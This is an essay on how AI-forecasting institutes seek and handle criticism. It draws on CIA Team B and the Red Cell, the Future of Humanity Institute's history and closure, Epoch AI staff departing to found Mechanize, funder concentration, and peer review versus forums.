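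In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that gave dates roughly three years later, mainly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before AI fully automates coding. Titotal had criticized something close to this in the old model, but the group also had other critics and new data, so it's hard to say how much titotal's critique contributed. The accelerating curve remained in dispute.

### Team B and the selection of critics

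In 1976 the CIA let outsiders challenge its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Some strategists had complained, with reason, that it had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, approved three outside panels with access to secret intelligence. Two covered technical subjects, air defence and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet aims and is the one people usually call Team B.

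The organisers deliberately chose members for that panel who already took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had missed this because it assumed they thought like Americans. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235.

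The panel also reasoned badly from missing evidence. It found no sign that the Soviet Union had a way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this might mean such a system was already in use. Even if a secret system had an 80% chance of escaping notice, finding nothing would be more likely if the system didn't exist (about 100%) than if it did (80%), so finding nothing is slight evidence against the system.

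Team B had some influence. The CIA's estimate that year was gloomier than the previous one, though historians disagree about how much of the shift was due to the panel, and leaks helped opponents of arms control make their case. Later evidence suggests that the estimate moved in the wrong direction. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that in every year from 1974 to 1986 the agency had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Pipes's defenders reply that the panel was writing about intentions, and that Soviet planners did prepare seriously to fight a nuclear war. The evidence on that is more mixed, but it doesn't make the panel's forecasts of weapons more accurate.

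The members were sincere dissenters, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that such people are more useful than people playing devil's advocate. But they all thought the CIA was not alarmed enough. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel had represented only one segment of opinion. Nobody set up a team of people who thought the CIA was too alarmed, and such a team might have found the larger error. An institute that thinks AI will transform the world soon should therefore invite critics who think it is too cautious as well as critics who think it is too excited. It could ask each critic for a few probabilities beforehand, to check that the critics' estimates fall on both sides of its own.

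### A permanent unit for uncomfortable ideas

The CIA's Red Cell is permanent, unlike Team B, which worked for a few months on one estimate. George Tenet, the agency's director, created it just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He asked a small group of analysts, most of whom weren't terrorism specialists, to think about threats in ways their colleagues weren't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Staff rotate through the unit, which should make it harder for them to settle into a house view. They write short papers that often start from a "what if" question. In one from 2010, which WikiLeaks published, they considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

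The unit's success is hard to judge because most of its papers are secret, and a paper that asks "what if" can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can. Such papers are meant to make readers give weight to possibilities they would otherwise have given none, and an official who reads one may prepare better without leaving any evidence of its influence. Former members and directors have praised the unit, but they aren't neutral.

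The unit also didn't prevent the agency's best-known mistake of that period. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A Senate committee reported in 2004 that they hadn't used red teams or similar methods to challenge this conclusion. A standing unit can only help with questions that it is sent or is free to choose, and people are least likely to send it the beliefs they are surest of. A small institute could let its critics choose what to challenge.

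### What the successful cases had in common

Criticism had the clearest effect on GiveWell and the *AI 2027* model. Outsiders could inspect both calculations and point to a particular step, so each team could check the objection without first changing its worldview. Someone was responsible for replying in public, which made it harder to praise a critic and then do nothing. GiveWell also had upcoming grants that depended on the answer.

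Contests about whole worldviews lacked most of this, and apparently changed little. The reason may lie more in the questions than in the contests. A mistake in a spreadsheet is easier to demonstrate than a mistaken belief about 2070, so an institute that collects only the criticisms it can easily check may correct many small errors and keep a large one. It can make its larger claims easier to check by publishing the steps and probabilities behind them, as Carlsmith did, so that critics can dispute each one.

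As with the debates about AI risk, persuasion is a poor measure of success, and Team B shows that people can change their minds for the worse. An institute can record whether it understood each objection, how it responded and why, so that others can check the decision when more is known.

Published cases are also likely to make the practice look better than it is. An organisation that has just improved its estimates has good reason to write about it, while one that received nothing useful, or ignored what it received, can stay quiet. Suppose 20 institutes ask for criticism and five of them change something important. If 80% of those five and 20% of the other 15 publish an account, readers will see four successes and three failures, a success rate of 57% when the true rate is 25%. An institute could reduce this bias by announcing, before it opens a contest, that it will publish the results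 on a fixed date, including how many entries arrived and how much each judge's views changed.

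## Hiring, funding and publication in forecasting institutes

An institute might run a contest or commission a review every few years, but the rest of the time, the criticism it hears depends mostly on whom it hires, who pays for its work and where it publishes. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005, was unusual in all three respects. It started with three years of funding and closed in April 2024.

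Two histories of FHI have appeared since it closed, and both rely heavily on its own people. Sandberg (2024), who worked there from 2006, warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Ough interviewed former staff, including some who criticised how Bostrom ran the institute. Oxford answered his detailed questions with a short general statement. Asterisk, the magazine that published his article, discloses that it receives money from FHI's largest donor.

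### Shelter at the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom wanted to shield FHI's researchers from ordinary academic pressures so that they could work on large questions that belonged to no single discipline. They did not have to teach, and they held very few planning meetings and many discussions of ideas. According to Sandberg, FHI played down credentials, mainstream acceptance and "staying in one's lane", among other things.

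FHI took years to gain this freedom from funding and publication pressure. At first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. They also had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and produced 40 for journals between November 2005 and July 2007. Donors offered large sums without such conditions only later.

The main benefit was that people could work on a subject before it was respectable. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on risks to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg says that many of FHI's topics were derided at first and were part of normal debate some years later. But he is recalling the successes, and a fair test would also count the unusual ideas that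 led nowhere. Perhaps better evidence of good judgment is that FHI gave up its first speciality, the ethics of human enhancement. It wound down most of that work after 2010 because the likely impact looked small next to that of AI and global catastrophes, even though academics and the public were still interested.

FHI mixed philosophers with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, and Sandberg thinks this variety proved valuable. The university made this mix hard to achieve. FHI could hardly ever hire senior people from outside philosophy, and the rules favoured people with conventional academic careers.

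Most staff at FHI had contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that because firing people is almost impossible at Oxford, short contracts let FHI take a chance on someone unusual. He estimates that perhaps 30% were offered a chance to stay. He thinks this kept the people who loved the work and removed the careerists, but it could also have removed dissenters. If half of the new staff shared the director's view of the future, and the institute offered new contracts to 40% of them and 20% of the others, the overall rate would be 30%, matching his estimate, and two-thirds of those offered new contracts would share the director's view. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a researcher who doubts the premise of a project may look less enthusiastic about it. An institute that uses short contracts could record everyone's forecasts on arrival, then check whether the people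 it keeps differ from the people it lets go.

### What the shelter cost

Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in its relationship with the university and made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. "When epistemic and communicative practices diverge too much, misunderstandings proliferate," he writes. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

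In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university the next year, and many junior researchers went elsewhere. The freeze also left much of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 unspent. Bureaucracy also prevented FHI from expanding its forecasting. Jan Kulveit had led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and a donor offered to fund medium-range forecasts for the whole world, but accepting the grant through the university proved too difficult.

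The two sides disagree about who was to blame. FHI's staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, saying in his letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The university told Bostrom that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it. He had been suspended for part of 2023 over an email about race that he wrote in 1996 and has since repudiated. The university concluded that he did not hold racist views and told him that the email played no part in the closure.

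The Global Priorities Institute also studied very large questions, but it outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand. This single comparison is weak evidence that FHI's subject matter was not the whole problem. An institute can probably free its researchers from teaching and paperwork without losing touch with nearby colleagues, who are a ready source of sceptical criticism. We can't tell from either institute's history whether this freedom made FHI's forecasts more accurate, because nobody ran a similar group without it.

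### Three researchers leave Epoch AI

A different risk of hiring for variety is that people with different views will also act on them. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, which announced that it would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". It now sells such training environments to leading AI companies. Besiroglu had helped to found Epoch in 2022 (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, Fortune).

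Many people who worried about AI felt let down. *Chris_Leong's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, argued that forecasting organisations need to be more careful about whom they hire. Chris_Leong agreed that they should employ people with diverse views, to counter bias, and that outsiders should be able to talk to them freely. But he thought both depend on trust, which breaks down if staff who are less worried about AI use what they learn to speed up its development. A funder who wants AI to go well would then have less reason to support the organisation, however good its research. He treated whom to believe as a separate question from whom to hire or fund, and thought everyone should listen to the best forecasters, whatever they think about risk.

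An Epoch employee replied that this attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". People will naturally use their knowledge for the purposes they think best, the employee wrote, and the AI safety community would be worse off if it relied only on forecasts from its own advocates. Another commenter asked what diversity of viewpoints means if you must be certain that nobody you hire will ever do something you consider harmful. A third compared Mechanize's founders with employees who leave OpenAI because they fear its products are unsafe. Few of the people angry with Mechanize would want those employees to use their knowledge only in ways OpenAI approves of.

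Some critics blamed Epoch's management instead. They thought it should have avoided projects that could help AI companies, and shouldn't have let someone like Besiroglu choose projects. But he was associate director from the start, and Chris_Leong himself doubted that an organisation could permanently bar a competent person from leadership without damaging relations among its staff.

The main issue is how closely beliefs and conduct go together. Someone who thinks AI will bring great wealth and little danger has good reason to help build it, so screening applicants for future conduct partly screens them for that belief. Suppose an institute has 100 good applicants, half of whom think AI is very dangerous. Two people in that half and ten in the other would later work on speeding up AI. Rejecting the less worried half would prevent ten of the twelve cases, but the institute would also lose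 40 people who would never have done that work. The remaining staff would agree about the danger, but their agreement would be weak evidence because they had been selected for it.

Staff hired through a screen of this kind could disagree about timing, because some people expect AGI to take decades and still think it dangerous. But the institute would lack the people most likely to say that the danger is exaggerated. Beliefs also change after hiring. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote during the dispute that he had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. An institute that wanted to use its staff's beliefs to guarantee their conduct would have to discourage that kind of learning.

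### Varied opinions with limits on conduct

Chris_Leong wanted people to explore a middle course in which an institute hires people with a range of opinions but agrees with them on how they may use what they learn. Several professions work like this. Doctors disagree about politics and medicine but keep patients' secrets, and people with inside information about a company may not trade on it, whatever they think of the law.

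These examples are all fairly narrow. A doctor knows which facts are confidential. A rule against using anything you learned in ways that harm the cause of the people who told you is much harder to follow, because nobody can forget general lessons about which AI methods work. It's also unclear who would decide what counts as harm. Contracts that forbid former staff from joining or starting a competitor are unenforceable in some places. If the rule were strict enough to have stopped Mechanize, people who think faster AI is good would probably refuse to sign it, so the institute would still be selecting staff by their beliefs.

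The middle course seems workable if it covers specific conduct, but not if it requires a promise never to speed up AI. An institute could require staff to keep unreleased benchmark problems secret, to declare outside financial interests, and to stop working on a project once they plan to start a business based on it. A rule that wouldn't also bind someone who leaves to campaign for a ban on AI is probably a test of opinion. Rules like these protect people who share information in confidence, but they would not satisfy anyone whose real objection is that the founders are building automation at all.

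### When most of the money comes from one funder

Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows how much one research group depends on a single donor. It lists donations of at least $70,000. Those with stated amounts total about $50.1 million through October 2026, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These figures exclude smaller gifts and Epoch's commercial income. Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million of its total in October 2026, but its share would still be 93% without that month's donations.

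The same funder supported much of the other work on forecasting AI. It commissioned the Metaculus forecasts from 2019 and paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. It also gave FHI £14.9 million in two grants, more than three times the roughly £4.4 million that Sandberg lists from FHI's main earlier sources. Before 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors.

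A funder can influence forecasts without asking anyone to change what they write. Groups whose view it finds implausible may produce less or close, and staff elsewhere may avoid conclusions they expect it to dislike. Suppose each funder has a 25% chance of withdrawing after an unwelcome finding. An institute with one funder then has a 25% chance of losing all its income. With four equal funders who decide independently, its expected loss is still a quarter of its income, but the chance of losing all of it is only 0.4%. Having four funders helps much less if they take each other's advice, because they may all withdraw together.

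Chris_Leong expected the Mechanize affair to make fundraising harder for Epoch, where Mechanize's founders had worked. But Coefficient Giving gave Epoch about $26 million in 2026, after Epoch's director had publicly expressed doubts about AI risk. This funder evidently didn't require Epoch to share its view of the danger, though outsiders can't know what the two discussed or how a smaller group with the same opinions would have fared. During the dispute, some people asked whether an organisation should return unspent money if its views change. That makes sense if the donor paid for advocacy, but if the donor paid for accurate forecasts, it would punish staff for learning. Donors and institutes should therefore state at the start which of these the money is for.

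Epoch AI's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as investment firms and governments. As safeguards, it says that it considers whether it will keep full editorial control before accepting a partner, prefers work it can publish, and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The disclosure commitment addresses a problem with FrontierMath, whose contributors learned of OpenAI's role too late. Epoch AI also says that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world.

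Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains would come in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives a publisher of AI forecasts a financial interest in AI's growth. Disclosure helps readers account for this, and would help more if it included the size of the holdings.

None of these safeguards affects which questions get funded. More funders would help, but when FHI had to raise money from several sources, its researchers spent time on projects they thought less important. A single sympathetic donor later freed them from that. An institute could compromise by accepting one large unrestricted grant and keeping enough money from other sources to survive for a year or two without it.

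### Journals, forums and self-published reports

Outside checking matters most for arguments about unlikely disasters. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed why while they were at FHI. When an argument implies that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the risk it calculates. The total probability is

P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

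Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such arguments has a fatal flaw, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if this one did. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Good reviewers who halve the chance of a flaw would therefore roughly halve the estimated risk, while a more precise calculation within the argument would hardly change it. "Probing the Improbable" applied this reasoning to fears that particle accelerators could destroy the planet, and found earlier safety analyses somewhat flawed.

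A journal editor usually asks two or three specialist referees to read the whole paper, while a forum post may reach hundreds of people, most of whom skim it. Referees often stay anonymous, so they can criticise someone who might later judge their own work. If readers notice errors independently, two referees with a 40% chance each will catch an error 64% of the time, and a hundred forum readers with a 1% chance each will catch it 63% of the time. But if everyone on the forum shares the mistaken belief behind an error, extra readers hardly help, while a referee from another field might see it at once. Referees share assumptions too, especially if they all come from one discipline or one circle of friends.

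Forums are much faster than journals. titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model appeared about two months after the scenario, when a journal might still have been waiting for its referees, and the pseudonym gave titotal some of the protection of anonymous review. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* calls time the organisation's scarcest resource and explains that early feedback helps it keep up with AI. This argument for speed is persuasive for a forecast about next year, since a slow review could finish after the question has resolved, but a forecast about 2045 can wait for review.

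Self-published reports vary the most in quality, because the institute chooses whether anyone checks them. They can include code and data that outsiders can test, but specialists outside the institute's circle may never hear of them.

Who reads the work may make the biggest difference to an institute in a bubble. In 2006 FHI helped to start Overcoming Bias, a blog that later gave rise to the forum LessWrong. Anyone at FHI who later posted on LessWrong got responses from a community that FHI had helped to create. When AI researchers doubted that AI safety contained any real science, FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences, where the doubters, who had no prior reason to like the work, would review it. Sandberg thinks this helped to establish the field's credibility.

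Formal publication doesn't ensure that readers understand the result. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked on a programme linked to FHI, estimated in a journal article that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, and Sandberg calls the claim widely misunderstood. An institute that needs speed and outside expertise could post a report immediately with its data, pay a specialist from another field to review it in public, and submit the arguments that its long-range forecasts depend on to a journal with independent editors and referees.
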